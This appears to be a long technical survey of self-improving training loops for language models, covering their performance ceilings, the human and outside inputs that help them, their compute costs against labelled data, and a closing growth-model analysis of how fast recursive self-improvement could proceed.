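| 4 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 2.27 | 2.33 |

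The total error falls for three rounds and then rises, although the procedure never changes. With four times as much noise, it would keep falling until round five, because the first model would have more errors to remove. If the loop ran forever, the model would lose the whole pattern and predict zero every time. The turning point depends on the inputs varying more in some directions than in others. If they varied equally in every direction, noise and signal would shrink at the same rate, and the total error would only rise or only fall.

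The theory covers linear regression rather than language models, and its loop has no filter or reward. It still shows, in a minimal case, that a rise and fall can occur without reward hacking or worsening problems. It also predicts that weak patterns disappear before strong ones, much as rare solutions did in the reinforcement learning experiments.

### Learnable information gain

Accuracy shows a decline only once it has begun, and measuring it requires problems with known answers. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* proposes an earlier signal based on the training data alone. After each round, a separate model with 160 million parameters trains on that round's problems and answers. The researchers then measure how well it predicts the next round's data. If the cost of a text is the average negative log-probability of its tokens, the learnable information gain of round *t* is

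*C*(*t*) = average cost of round *t*'s data − average cost of round *t* − 1's data

where the small model trained on round *t* − 1 supplies both costs. A positive value means that the new data contains patterns the small model hasn't learned. If the two rounds are alike, the value is zero.

If the small model matched the earlier round exactly, the gain would equal the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rounds (a measure of how far the new data departs from the old) plus the change in entropy. These two terms can cancel. Suppose half of one round's problems are algebra and half geometry, and the next round is 90% algebra. A small model that has learned only the even split needs one bit to predict each problem's type in either round, so the gain is zero even though the data has changed and become less varied. Random text would produce a high gain despite containing nothing to learn, so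 the measure captures unfamiliarity more than learnability.

In a 15-round run with Qwen3-4B-Base, the gain reached zero at round three and accuracy peaked at round four. The paper describes this run as R-Zero in one place and as a simpler in-house loop elsewhere. It probably used the simpler loop, because a run labelled R-Zero in the appendix peaked at round nine. The table shows results on 500 test problems, with eight solutions sampled for each.

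| Round | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@8 (%) | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6 | 73.8 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3 | 74.6 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0 | 75.4 | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3 | 68.6 | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9 | 55.6 | 1.41 |

Single-answer accuracy fell along with pass@8, unlike in the runs by Yue and colleagues. The number of different correct solutions fell partly because there were fewer correct solutions overall. But the model was also repeating itself more, since the share of correct solutions that were different fell from about 77% at round four to 61% at round fifteen. Wrong pseudo-labels are an unlikely cause, because the loop graded its answers against an answer key.

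The paper's stopping rule ends training once the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. Across six loops, accuracy averaged 46.3% when the rule stopped training, compared with 39.0% after 15 rounds. Stopping when accuracy on held-out problems no longer improved gave 47.0%, and the best saved versions averaged 47.2%. The rule is therefore most useful when no problems with known answers are available. It also assumes that the task stays the same. When a loop switched from mathematics to programming, the warning came two rounds after the peak unless the researchers retrained the small model on programming data.

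*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* uses a measure called epiplexity, which is meant to separate patterns from randomness. The shortest description of a dataset can be thought of as a program that captures its patterns, followed by the details the program can't predict. Epiplexity is the length of the program. Random text has low epiplexity because its description is almost all unpredictable details. The value also depends on the learner, since data that looks random to a small model may contain patterns that a larger one can find.

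In small experiments with the programming tasks from Absolute Zero, epiplexity fluctuated sharply during self-play instead of rising, and the solver got worse. The researchers argue that a lasting loop needs a proposer and verifier that keep up with the solver, a growing model or reasoning budget, and new information from outside. They did not run a loop with all three, so their experiments support their explanation of why loops stall more than their proposal for sustaining them. They also note that few others have validated epiplexity yet.

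### Whether a closed loop can add information

The strongest claim about these loops is that a closed one can't add information at all. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* derives it from the data-processing inequality. Let *P*(*t*) be the model after round *t* and *X* the ability it is trying to acquire. If the loop uses nothing about *X* except what the model already contains, then

*I*(*P*(*t* + 1); *X*) ≤ *I*(*P*(*t*); *X*)

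where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The proof is sound, but mutual information takes no account of computation. The rules of multiplication determine the product of any two numbers, so a model that has learned the rules already contains every product in this sense. It may still be unable to multiply two ten-digit numbers.

Training can turn such implicit knowledge into a usable skill. SECToR's model, for example, learned to add much longer numbers by training on its own checked answers. The loop gave the model a new ability without adding any information about arithmetic. AlphaGo Zero did the same on a larger scale. The rules of Go determine which moves are best, but the program had to play an enormous amount to find good ones.

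*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* points out that creating a problem can be much easier than solving it. For example, a program can instantly multiply two large primes to produce a factoring problem and its answer. Such pairs are useful training data only if the solver can find a pattern in them. If solving is too much harder than creating, the answers look random to the solver and it learns nothing.

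The claim applies more strongly to facts about the world. A model that never learned the score of a basketball game can't derive it from the rules, and a majority vote among its answers will only return its most common guess. The loop would need a record of the game.

Whether the proof applies to mathematics and programming depends largely on whether a checker counts as part of the loop. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* counts checking against true answers as an outside signal, so the proof doesn't cover loops that use an answer key. An interpreter or a proof checker such as Lean is harder to classify, because the model may have learned the rules the program follows but can't apply them without error, as the program does.

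In practice, models stall long before they can solve in one attempt all the problems they could already solve in many. After 450 steps of training on true answers, the model tested by Yue and colleagues solved 28.3% of the test problems in one attempt. Its base model could solve 69.1% of them when given 256 attempts at each.

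## Which human inputs restart a stalled loop

An outside input may help a stalled model make better use of what it already knows, or it may add something the model lacks. Researchers have tried example problems, documents, demonstrations of good answers, fresh problems without answers, and better filters. Hardly any experiments test whether a loop that has levelled off improves again after one of these inputs is added. Most compare runs with and without the input, which can show that it raises the highest performance a loop reaches, but not that it would restart a stalled loop.

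### A few thousand example problems

R-Few adds example problems to R-Zero, whose proposer came to write repetitive and often faulty ones. Yu, Liang and colleagues (*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, 2025) drew the examples at random from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers mined from the web. One version used 1% of the collection (about 2,300 problems) and another used 5% (about 11,600).

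The proposer receives zero to five of these examples each time it writes a problem, with instructions that encourage it not to be limited by them. Its reward is the same as in R-Zero. The paper also describes a term for similarity to the human examples but leaves it out of the reward formula, so it is unclear whether the loop used it.

The solver trains on the examples too. It attempts every human and generated problem eight times, and the filter keeps those the solver gets right between 30% and 70% of the time. As the solver improves, the human problems it has mastered drop out and harder ones take their place. Human problems also get extra weight in the reward, because the generated ones could otherwise crowd them out. The proposer trains for five steps and the solver for ten, and this cycle repeats ten times.

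The table shows average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning for two sizes of Qwen3 base model. General-Reasoner is a model trained on all of WebInstruct.

| Training | Labelled problems | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

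The larger R-Few model scored 0.7 points higher on average than General-Reasoner, using a twentieth of the labelled data. That lead comes from AMC, a small set of competition problems on which R-Few scored 72.3 and General-Reasoner 64.8. On the other eight tests, General-Reasoner was ahead by an average of 0.1 points, so the two are about level. The smaller R-Few model was 3.6 points behind General-Reasoner.

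It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the loop. The 5% version used more labelled problems than the 7,500 in the MATH training set, and no run trained the solver on those problems alone. The ablations also don't separate the effect of the examples shown to the proposer from the effect of those the solver practised on. They do show that training the proposer matters, since without it the 8B model's mathematics average fell from 71.0 to 68.0, close to R-Zero's 67.6.

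The examples seemed to keep the proposer from drifting. In R-Zero, a measure of word variety fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 steps. It rose again later, but only as the problems became much longer, and longer texts contain more distinct word pairs. In R-Few, both length and variety stayed stable. The problems got harder in both loops, judging by how often the original 8B model's answers differed from Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But this measure can't distinguish hard problems from faulty ones, since two models may also disagree about a question with no clear answer.

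People can also partly control what the model learns by choosing the examples. Examples from one subject mostly improved performance in that subject, though mathematics examples helped in other subjects too.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that strong reasoning is already latent in a pretrained model and that very few examples can bring it out. This may explain why such a small set helps. If R-Few works this way, more examples of the same kind should eventually stop helping. Yu and colleagues say only that R-Few "delays" the plateau seen in R-Zero.

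### Documents the solver cannot see

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the proposer 20,000 web documents, without questions or answers, instead of examples. The proposer reads a passage, writes a question about it and takes the answer from the text. The solver, which is the same model, must answer without the passage. The proposer has information that the solver lacks, so the loop doesn't need a majority vote to label the problem.

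One passage gives the diameters of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer generated a question that simply required the Moon's diameter. Later, it generated one about an alien planet whose moon and star have those same diameters. The moon orbits at 374,000 km and exactly covers the star during an eclipse, and the question is how far away the star is. The star is about 400 times as wide as the moon, so it is about 400 times as far away, or roughly 150 million km, which matches the Earth–Sun distance in the passage.

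A document doesn't guarantee a correct label for a question like this. The proposer has to construct the problem so that a number in the text is the answer, and nothing outside the model checks whether it did.

On 11 tests, SPICE raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 35.8 to 44.9, while R-Zero reached 39.5 under the same conditions. In the ablation, the loop reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them, so the documents account for about three of the eight points gained. The full loop's two scores, 44.9 and 43.9, differ by a point, so small differences between versions mean little.

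As in R-Few, the choice of material affected what improved. The model averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning with only mathematical documents, compared with 44.4 and 37.0 with only general ones.

The solver was still improving late in the run. At step 200, it answered 55% of the proposer's questions correctly, and later versions answered up to 85% of the questions from that same proposer. Liu and colleagues call the documents a "near-inexhaustible" source, but the run ended after 640 steps and used each document only about four times on average. It was probably too short to show what happens once the proposer has asked most of the useful questions in a collection.

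### Demonstrations and the ceiling they set

In self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, the outside input is a fixed set of answers for the model to imitate. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, started with a seven-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 200,000 dialogues, and reused 50,000 of them. In each round, the model answers the prompts from these dialogues, then trains to prefer the original answers to its own. For a prompt *x*, a demonstration *y* and the model's own answer *y′*, training increases

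λ log [*p*new(*y|x*) / *p*old(*y|x*)] − λ log [*p*new(*y′|x*) / *p*old(*y′|x*)]

This quantity grows when the new model becomes more likely than the old one to write the demonstration, or less likely to write the old model's answer. Nobody grades the answers, so the old model's answer counts as the worse one even when it is better than the demonstration.

Once the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations, there is no consistent difference left to learn from. Chen and colleagues prove that the loop stops at this point and, with a suitable λ, only there. If training finds the best possible model in each round, the new probabilities are proportional to

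*p*old(*y|x*)^(1 − 1/λ) × *p*data(*y|x*)^(1/λ)

where *p*data is the distribution of the demonstrations. Suppose there is one right and one wrong answer to a problem, the demonstrations are right 80% of the time and the model 20% of the time. With a λ of 2, the model's accuracy rises to 50%, 67%, 74% and 77% over four rounds and approaches 80%. A model that started at 90% would fall towards 80% instead. Demonstrations can therefore restart this kind of loop only if they are better than what the model already writes.

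In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse SPIN as a form of imitation learning, in which a learner tries to make its behaviour indistinguishable from an expert's. They prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrations and the model shrinks in every round, by at least half when λ is 2. The proof requires a λ of at least 1, but the corresponding setting in their experiments was 0.001, so the proof is a better guide to where the loop ends than to how quickly it gets there.

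The measured gains shrink, as the theory suggests. Over four rounds, the average score of Chen and colleagues' model on six tests rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two together 1.04. Li and colleagues ran a more stable variant of SPIN on Qwen3-4B for six rounds. The model's average on four tests rose from 63.2 to 65.6, 66.3 and 66.7 in the first three rounds, then levelled off. These scores don't measure how closely the model's answers resemble the demonstrations, so it may have stalled before it matched them.

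It is also unclear how much the loop adds to ordinary training on the same demonstrations. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, further fine-tuning on the dialogues added less than one point. But in Li and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-4B, three rounds of the original SPIN averaged 64.8, and ordinary fine-tuning averaged 64.9.

### More problems without answers

A loop with a usable verifier may need only more problems. In *RemoteZero*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to find places in aerial photographs that meet a described need, such as somewhere to land during an emergency evacuation. The model draws a box on the photograph, a program cuts out that area, and a verifier judges whether it fits the request. The verifier is an external model at first, then a frozen copy of the previous round's model in each later round.

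A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true area is at least half of the total area the two cover. By this measure, accuracy on the test set rose from 63.19% after the first round to 71.29% after the sixth, but the last round added only 0.52 points. The best model trained on labelled areas reached 68.11%, though its boxes followed the true boundaries more closely on average.

Yao and colleagues tested whether the shortage of data caused the plateau by doubling the number of requests at each stage to simulate a growing collection. The model's accuracy and its reliability as a judge both kept improving, with substantial gains even in the later stages. The researchers conclude that the plateau came mainly from the limited data, not from an inherent limit of the method.

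Of these experiments, this one is closest to a restart, but the larger sets came from the same dataset as the original run. It shows that the loop benefits from more requests, but it does not show that the finished sixth-round model would have gone above 71.29% with new photographs. The result may also depend on the task. Yao and colleagues point out that objects rarely overlap in pictures taken from above, which makes a cropped area relatively easy to judge. In a loop with a poor judge, more unlabelled problems could produce more wrong labels.

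### What "no outside data" leaves in

Crescent is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a model needs outside data to improve. *The Self-Improvement Paradox* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it produced gains in mathematics without any starting problems or help from a stronger model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 75,000 word problems and rewrote those that were too similar to others. It then answered each problem five times, and the majority answer became the label. Fine-tuning on the results raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 34.5% to 63.3%.

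That was its accuracy when the prompt contained only the question. With five worked examples in the prompt, the original model already scored 75.8%, and training raised this only to 77.6%. So training seems mostly to have made the model better at using an ability it already had. Sun and colleagues argue that training did more than improve the format of the answers. Their evidence is that better instructions alone raised the original model's accuracy only to 45.1%, and that GPT-4o, when it sorted the 453 questions that changed from wrong to right, attributed only 63 to the form of the answer. But worked examples can improve a model's reasoning without any training, so this evidence doesn't show that the model gained a new ability.

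People's choices also guided the result. The prompt asked for "a diverse math word problem requiring multi-step reasoning", which closely describes the tests. A separate small model measured how similar the problems were, and the researchers set the threshold for a near-copy. With five examples in the prompt, training on unfiltered problems and single answers lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 70.6%. Removing near-copies and voting on the answers turned that loss into a small gain. The starting models had already been trained as assistants, and Sun and colleagues did not test the method on base models.

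The experiment doesn't show how far such a loop could improve a model, because the model generated data and retrained only once. Accuracy was roughly the same with 150,000 problems as with 75,000. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes another method that starts without curated data. It acknowledges that people still have to design the prompts and that an ungrounded model can reinforce its own errors.

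The filter in RemoteZero contains similar choices. The verifier tends to accept very large boxes, which are more likely to include the right place, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for size. Without it, test accuracy was 65.88% instead of 71.29%. The verifier also did best with some of the surroundings in view. Accuracy was 71.29% with a 15% margin, 65.13% with no margin and 68.17% with a 20% margin. The penalty and the margin each affected accuracy by five or six points, while the loop's six rounds added about eight. The loop used no labelled areas for training, but the researchers needed them to compare these settings.

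Self-Guided Self-Play also gave a model human knowledge without adding labelled answers, by revising the instructions for the guide. Lee and colleagues did the same with difficulty scales.

### Human input or outside input

The table shows where some of these inputs came from and the score with and without each. The scores come from different tests, so they are comparable only within a row. For SPIN, the two scores are from before and after the loop. R-Few also changed the training schedule, so its row doesn't isolate the effect of the examples.

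| Input | Source | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,600 example problems (R-Few, 8B) | Web | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| 20,000 documents (SPICE, 4B) | Web | 40.7 | 43.9 |
| 50,000 demonstrations (SPIN, 7B) | OpenAI models | 58.1 | 63.2 |
| Size penalty (RemoteZero, 8B) | Researchers | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| Voting and removal of near-copies (Crescent, 8B) | Researchers | 70.6 | 77.6 |

Chen and colleagues describe SPIN's demonstrations as human data, but OpenAI's models produced the dialogues, so the loop imitated another model and its gains did not depend on human-written answers. Other loops also improved with outside help that did not come directly from people. Lean checks proofs without a person present, and labels from GPT-5.6-Sol helped R-Zero avoid its collapse.

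However, a stronger model is not always a good substitute for documents. Liu and colleagues had the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write the problems instead of SPICE's proposer. This helped the 4B Qwen model more than R-Zero did (43.0 against 39.5) but the 8B model slightly less (45.6 against 46.3). SPICE did better than the larger proposer with all four models tested. The comparison somewhat favors SPICE, because its proposer kept learning while the stronger model stayed fixed.

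A more direct test would give the same loop examples written by people in one run and by a model in another, matched in number and quality. None of these experiments does this. For now, the evidence suggests that the input has to supply information or checks that the loop lacks, whether or not a person produced it. A stronger model can supply them only as long as one exists, and its mistakes may resemble the weaker model's. A proof checker avoids both problems but works only where people can state the task formally.

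People still decided what each loop should get better at by choosing the subject of Crescent's problems, the documents for SPICE and the requests for RemoteZero. These choices may be part of the "external intelligence" that Nakamura and colleagues think successful loops depend on, and these experiments did not try to replace them.

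## What a round costs and how its gains compare with training on correct answers

Most of these inputs help a loop work without a full set of correct answers. The obvious alternative is to pay for those answers and train on them. The choice depends on how much each method improves the same model and how much it costs.

### Four strategies on the same puzzles

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* uses Knights and Knaves puzzles to make this comparison. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Bob were telling the truth, Ann would be a knight who had lied. Bob is therefore a knave, so Ann told the truth and is a knight. A program writes the puzzles and their solutions. Each extra person doubles the number of possible answers.

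The same model writes eight solutions to each puzzle and judges each one 16 times. A solution counts as right if at least 60% of the judgements accept it and as wrong if at least 60% reject it. The loop discards the rest, then uses DPO to train the model to prefer the right solutions over the wrong ones. In the comparison runs, a program with the true answers judges the solutions instead.

The researchers tried four strategies with Google's Gemma 3 4B. The model trained only on puzzles with two or three people, except in the easy-to-hard runs, where it moved on to puzzles with four or five. In the revision strategy, the model criticised and rewrote its solution up to four times, then learned from cases where it had rejected one version and accepted the next. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

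| Training | 2–3 people | 6–8 people | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| One round of self-judging | 70.9 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| One round with revision | 75.8 | 17.1 | 42.2 |
| Three rounds of self-judging | 75.2 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| Easy to hard, self-judged | 76.2 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| One round with true answers | 78.4 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
| Easy to hard, true answers | 84.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |

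Every strategy helped, but none did as well as a single round with true answers. The gains shrank from 9.7 points in the first round to 2.6 in the second and 0.8 in the third. The researchers tried four thresholds for accepting a solution in round three, and three of them left the model worse than it had been after round two. Pass@32 stayed at about 78% throughout, so the loop had mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

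More data didn't remove the plateau either. When the researchers trained the model on self-judged answers to open-ended prompts, increasing the training pairs from 20,000 to 40,000 brought little improvement and lowered accuracy on two of the tests.

True answers helped most in the second stage of the easy-to-hard runs, when the puzzles were harder. Using them only in that stage gave 53.3%, the same as using them in both, while using them only in the first stage gave 48.0% at best. Self-judging was therefore good enough for the easy puzzles.

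Huang and colleagues found a similar benefit in R-Zero from combining the loop with training on labelled problems. A four-billion-parameter model that went through the loop first scored 2.35 points higher than one trained only on the labelled problems.

### How a 12B model nearly caught up

Only Gemma 3 12B came close to matching its result with true answers, reaching 52.8% with revision against 53.6%. The researchers note that this is 98.5% of the accuracy with true answers, but the untrained model already had 89% of it. A stricter measure is the share of the improvement from true answers that a model can get by itself. The table compares one round of each kind of training, using the better self-judging strategy for each model.

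| Model | Before | Self-judged | True answers | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 12.5 | 13% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0 | 42.2 | 46.6 | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 52.8 | 53.6 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3 | 19.4 | 30.6 | 16% |

The share rises with size among the Gemma models, but the 7B Qwen model did far worse than the smaller 4B Gemma, so size alone doesn't explain it. Judging ability probably matters too. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong solutions, the 1B Gemma accepted 16 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones, which is close to guessing. The 4B model began only slightly better, accepting 26 right and 21 wrong, but after one round it accepted 31 right and 9 wrong. Even so, its gains shrank in later rounds.

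The 12B result may also look better than it is because the comparison stops after one round with true answers. For the 4B model, a second stage with true answers added almost seven points, bringing it to 53.3%, roughly level with the 12B model.

Standard reinforcement learning can also stall on these puzzles. In *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026), GRPO barely improved Gemma 3 1B on a set of 5,000 difficult puzzles, while a method that searched for better solutions to train on kept improving the model.

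### What 200 labels are worth

In many subjects, answers are much easier to get for easy problems than for hard ones. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EasyRL, a loop designed for this situation. In the main experiment, EasyRL used 2,000 fairly easy mathematics problems with correct answers and 18,000 harder ones without answers.

GRPO first trains the model on the labelled problems. The model then answers each unlabelled problem twice, and if the answers agree, that answer becomes the pseudo-label. If they differ, the model reviews both and either picks one or solves the problem again. The loop leaves the most uncertain problems for the next round.

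The researchers varied the share of labelled problems and compared EasyRL with GRPO trained on the labelled problems alone. The table shows the average score on five mathematics tests for two Qwen2.5-Math models, which scored 32.6 (1.5B) and 38.5 (7B) before this training.

| Labelled problems | GRPO, 1.5B | EasyRL, 1.5B | GRPO, 7B | EasyRL, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (1%) | 34.3 | 38.2 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
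| 1,000 (5%) | 34.9 | 39.7 | 44.9 | 47.1 |
| 2,000 (10%) | 35.7 | 40.3 | 43.3 | 50.6 |
| 4,000 (20%) | 35.1 | 40.9 | 44.9 | 48.5 |
| 6,000 (30%) | 37.1 | 40.7 | 47.2 | 49.1 |
| 20,000 (100%) | 39.5 | – | 49.5 | – |

With only a tenth of the labels, EasyRL appears to do about as well as GRPO does with all of them. Yu and colleagues conclude that EasyRL does better, but its lead comes from the 30 problems of AIME 2024. EasyRL solved three more of them than fully labelled GRPO with the 1.5B model and two more with the 7B model, enough to account for the whole difference in both cases. On the three larger tests, fully labelled GRPO was ahead by 1.9 points with the 1.5B model, and EasyRL was ahead by 0.4 points with the 7B model.

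Giving the loop 6,000 correct answers instead of 200 raised average scores on those three tests only slightly, from 52.9 to 53.0 for the 7B model and from 44.7 to 45.9 for the smaller model.

The first 200 labels seem to have been worth a few points, though this is less clear because Yu and colleagues didn't run the complete loop without any labels. Dropping the initial training on labelled problems lowered the smaller model's score by 2.0 points and the larger model's by 3.5. EMPO, a different method that used no labels, reached 38.5 with the smaller model, slightly more than EasyRL did with 200 labels, and 44.3 with the larger, about three points less than EasyRL.

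The 1.5B model plateaued even with the labels, scoring 37.1, 38.6, 40.3, 40.4 and 39.5 over five rounds. By round three, only about 14% of the newly selected problems had a correct pseudo-label.

### The bill for one round

Both labelling data and training without labels cost money. We can use R-Zero's published settings to estimate roughly how many texts its models generate in one round. The estimate assumes that the batch size of 128 refers to prompts, with four problems per prompt when the proposer trains and five answers per problem when the solver trains.

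| Step | Calculation | Generations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems for training the proposer | 5 × 128 × 4 | 2,560 | 2% |
| Answers to score those problems | 2,560 × 10 | 25,600 | 20% |
| Candidate problems for the solver | – | 8,000 | 6% |
| Answers for the majority votes | 8,000 × 10 | 80,000 | 64% |
| Answers for training the solver | 15 × 128 × 5 | 9,600 | 8% |
| Total | – | 125,760 | 100% |

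If suitable problems with an answer key were available, a round would need only the 9,600 answers generated in the solver's own training. The other 116,160 generations produce at most 1,920 labelled problems, or about 60 generations per problem. Because some labels are wrong, each correctly labelled problem takes about 77 generations in round one, when 79% of labels are right, and 96 in round three, when 63% are. These figures exclude the computation for updating the models and count a short problem the same as a long solution.

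Self-judging also takes a lot of computation. In the Knights and Knaves experiments, generating eight solutions and judging each one 16 times takes 136 generations per puzzle, compared with eight when a program checks the answers. Even so, extra judgements were usually a better use of computation than extra solutions.

In Self-Guided Self-Play, where Lean checks the proofs, most of the compute goes to proof attempts. The model makes eight attempts at each of 3,323 targets, or 26,584 per round. Each unsolved target can add ten more generations (a new theorem, eight attempts at it and a score from the guide), so 1,500 unsolved targets could add as many as 15,000. Generating the proofs took up to 64 GPUs, and checking them took up to 128 CPU workers.

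Using several models to vote can multiply the number of generations a round needs. In *Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025), a group of different models votes on each pseudo-label, and every model then trains on the result. If five solvers in R-Zero each wrote all ten answers and all five trained, a round would take about 587,000 generations, nearly five times as many as with one solver. Dividing the ten answers among the five models would add no generations for voting, so the total would be only about 164,000.

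Leaving the proposer untrained could also reduce computation. The loop in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) runs the model that writes its problems but doesn't train it. Skipping proposer training in R-Zero would avoid up to 28,160 generations, or 22%, but R-Zero's solver learned less from an untrained proposer.

These counts also omit the work of getting a loop to run well. Bailey and colleagues tested four learning rates for each of three baseline methods and compared the runs after 500,000 generations each. This comparison took about six million generations, almost as many as their main loop had used when it overtook the much larger prover. They don't say how many hours they spent revising the guide's instructions.

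### When labels become the better buy

Suppose each round costs *c*, the first round gains *g* points, and each later gain is a fraction *r* of the one before. The cost per point in round *t* is then

*c* / (*g* × *r*^(*t* − 1))

If *r* is one half, each point gained takes twice as much compute as it did in the previous round. In the Knights and Knaves experiments, *r* was about 0.3, so the compute per point more than tripled each round.

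In those experiments, the researchers also switched to true answers after zero, one and two self-judged rounds, which shows what true answers would have added at each stage. The last column below gives the break-even cost of a round with true answers, as a multiple of the cost of a self-judged round. At that cost, the two kinds of round are equally good value.

| Round | Gain from self-judging | Rounds' worth of cost per point | Gain from true answers | Break-even cost |
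|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7 | 0.10 | 15.6 | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.38 | 12.5 | 4.8 times |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 9.3 | 11.6 times |

A self-judged round takes 136 generations per puzzle and a round with true answers takes eight, so the generations saved can go toward obtaining labels. On this count, a true answer is worth obtaining if it takes the equivalent of at most about 210 generations in round one, 650 in round two and 1,570 in round three.

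True answers to these puzzles are practically free, so self-judging is never more cost-effective. For a hard competition problem, an expert might need an hour, which costs far more than 1,570 answers from a small model, so it makes sense to start with self-judging. But the break-even price rises so quickly that even if true answers cost ten times as much, the switch to them would come only about two rounds later.

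The ceiling also limits the gains from further rounds. If the gains kept shrinking at the same rate, all rounds after the third would add a total of about 0.3 points. The model would finish near 44.4%, below the 46.6% it reached with one round of training on true answers. This projection rests on only three gains, each from the best threshold in its round. Other loops may flatten more slowly. On the kind of curve Bailey and colleagues fitted, with *B* equal to 1, when the number of attempts doubles late in a run, the next point takes about four times as many attempts to gain.

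A better verifier only has to be built once and can be used in every later round, so it suits loops that will grade many problems. It can also improve grading more than a larger model would. In *Tempo-Zero*, majority voting would have mislabelled 56.8% of the questions with a 4B model and 48.2% with an 8B one, so doubling the model's size would still have left nearly half the labels wrong. The program that supplied the reference answers had to discard fewer than 1% of its grading criteria on a second check. Once the loop's gains flatten, a better verifier is worth adding if wrong grades are the cause, but it won't help much if the loop has run out of useful problems.

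### What small models leave open

Few papers report total computation, so it is hard to compare how much different loops use. Bailey and colleagues are unusual in reporting a running count of generations and a total of more than six billion tokens, but they don't convert these into GPU-hours. Yu and colleagues say they used eight H200 GPUs, but not for how long.

Most of these loops also ran on models with eight billion parameters or fewer, and how their computing needs and gains would change with size is uncertain. A model ten times as large needs roughly ten times as much computation to generate each token. Larger models also tend to start with higher scores, which leaves less to gain. Training on correct answers added 15.6 points to the 4B Gemma's score but only 6.1 to the 12B version's.

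Better judging could make up for some of this. On small samples of Knights and Knaves solutions, the 4B Gemma judged 53% to 60% correctly, depending on the prompt, while the 27B version judged 68% to 90% correctly. But this advantage may not last as models get better at solving problems. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested models from two frontier families on 86 AIME problems. The models produced at least one correct answer in eight attempts far more often than they could pick it out, and the gap widened as the models became more capable. A large model may therefore have more good answers to learn from and still need outside help to identify them.

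## What these ceilings imply for the pace of recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improvement helps produce the next, could continue even if models that train on their own answers stall within a few rounds. Such a stall shows only that returns shrink in that smaller loop. A laboratory's returns can also shrink without slowing its progress if its research effort grows fast enough, and better AI adds to that effort.

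### How strong the feedback has to be

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the growth model behind several recent studies, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. *L* is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above zero, because new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

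For software to improve at a steady percentage rate, *L*^λ has to grow as fast as *A*^β. Each doubling of research effort therefore supports λ/β doublings of software quality, and this ratio is called *r* here. (The paper uses the same letter for a related exponent.)

While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as a laboratory can hire. Once AI does it, better software also means more research effort, since the same computers can do more work. If *C* is the amount of computing power, then *L* = *C* × *A*, and with *C* fixed the equation becomes

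d*A*/d*t* = constant × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if *r* is above 1. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, the first five take 26 months instead of 30. The model predicts infinitely fast progress after about seven and a half years, so it must stop being accurate before then. If β is 0.8 instead, *r* is 0.75 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

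But a laboratory's computing power doesn't stay fixed. If it grows at a rate *g*, then below the threshold, software improves at a long-run rate of *rg* without feedback and *rg*/(1 − *r*) with it.

| *r* | Pace with feedback, as a multiple of the pace without it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 |

A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress for as long as computing power keeps growing.

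### Estimates of r and the need for experiments

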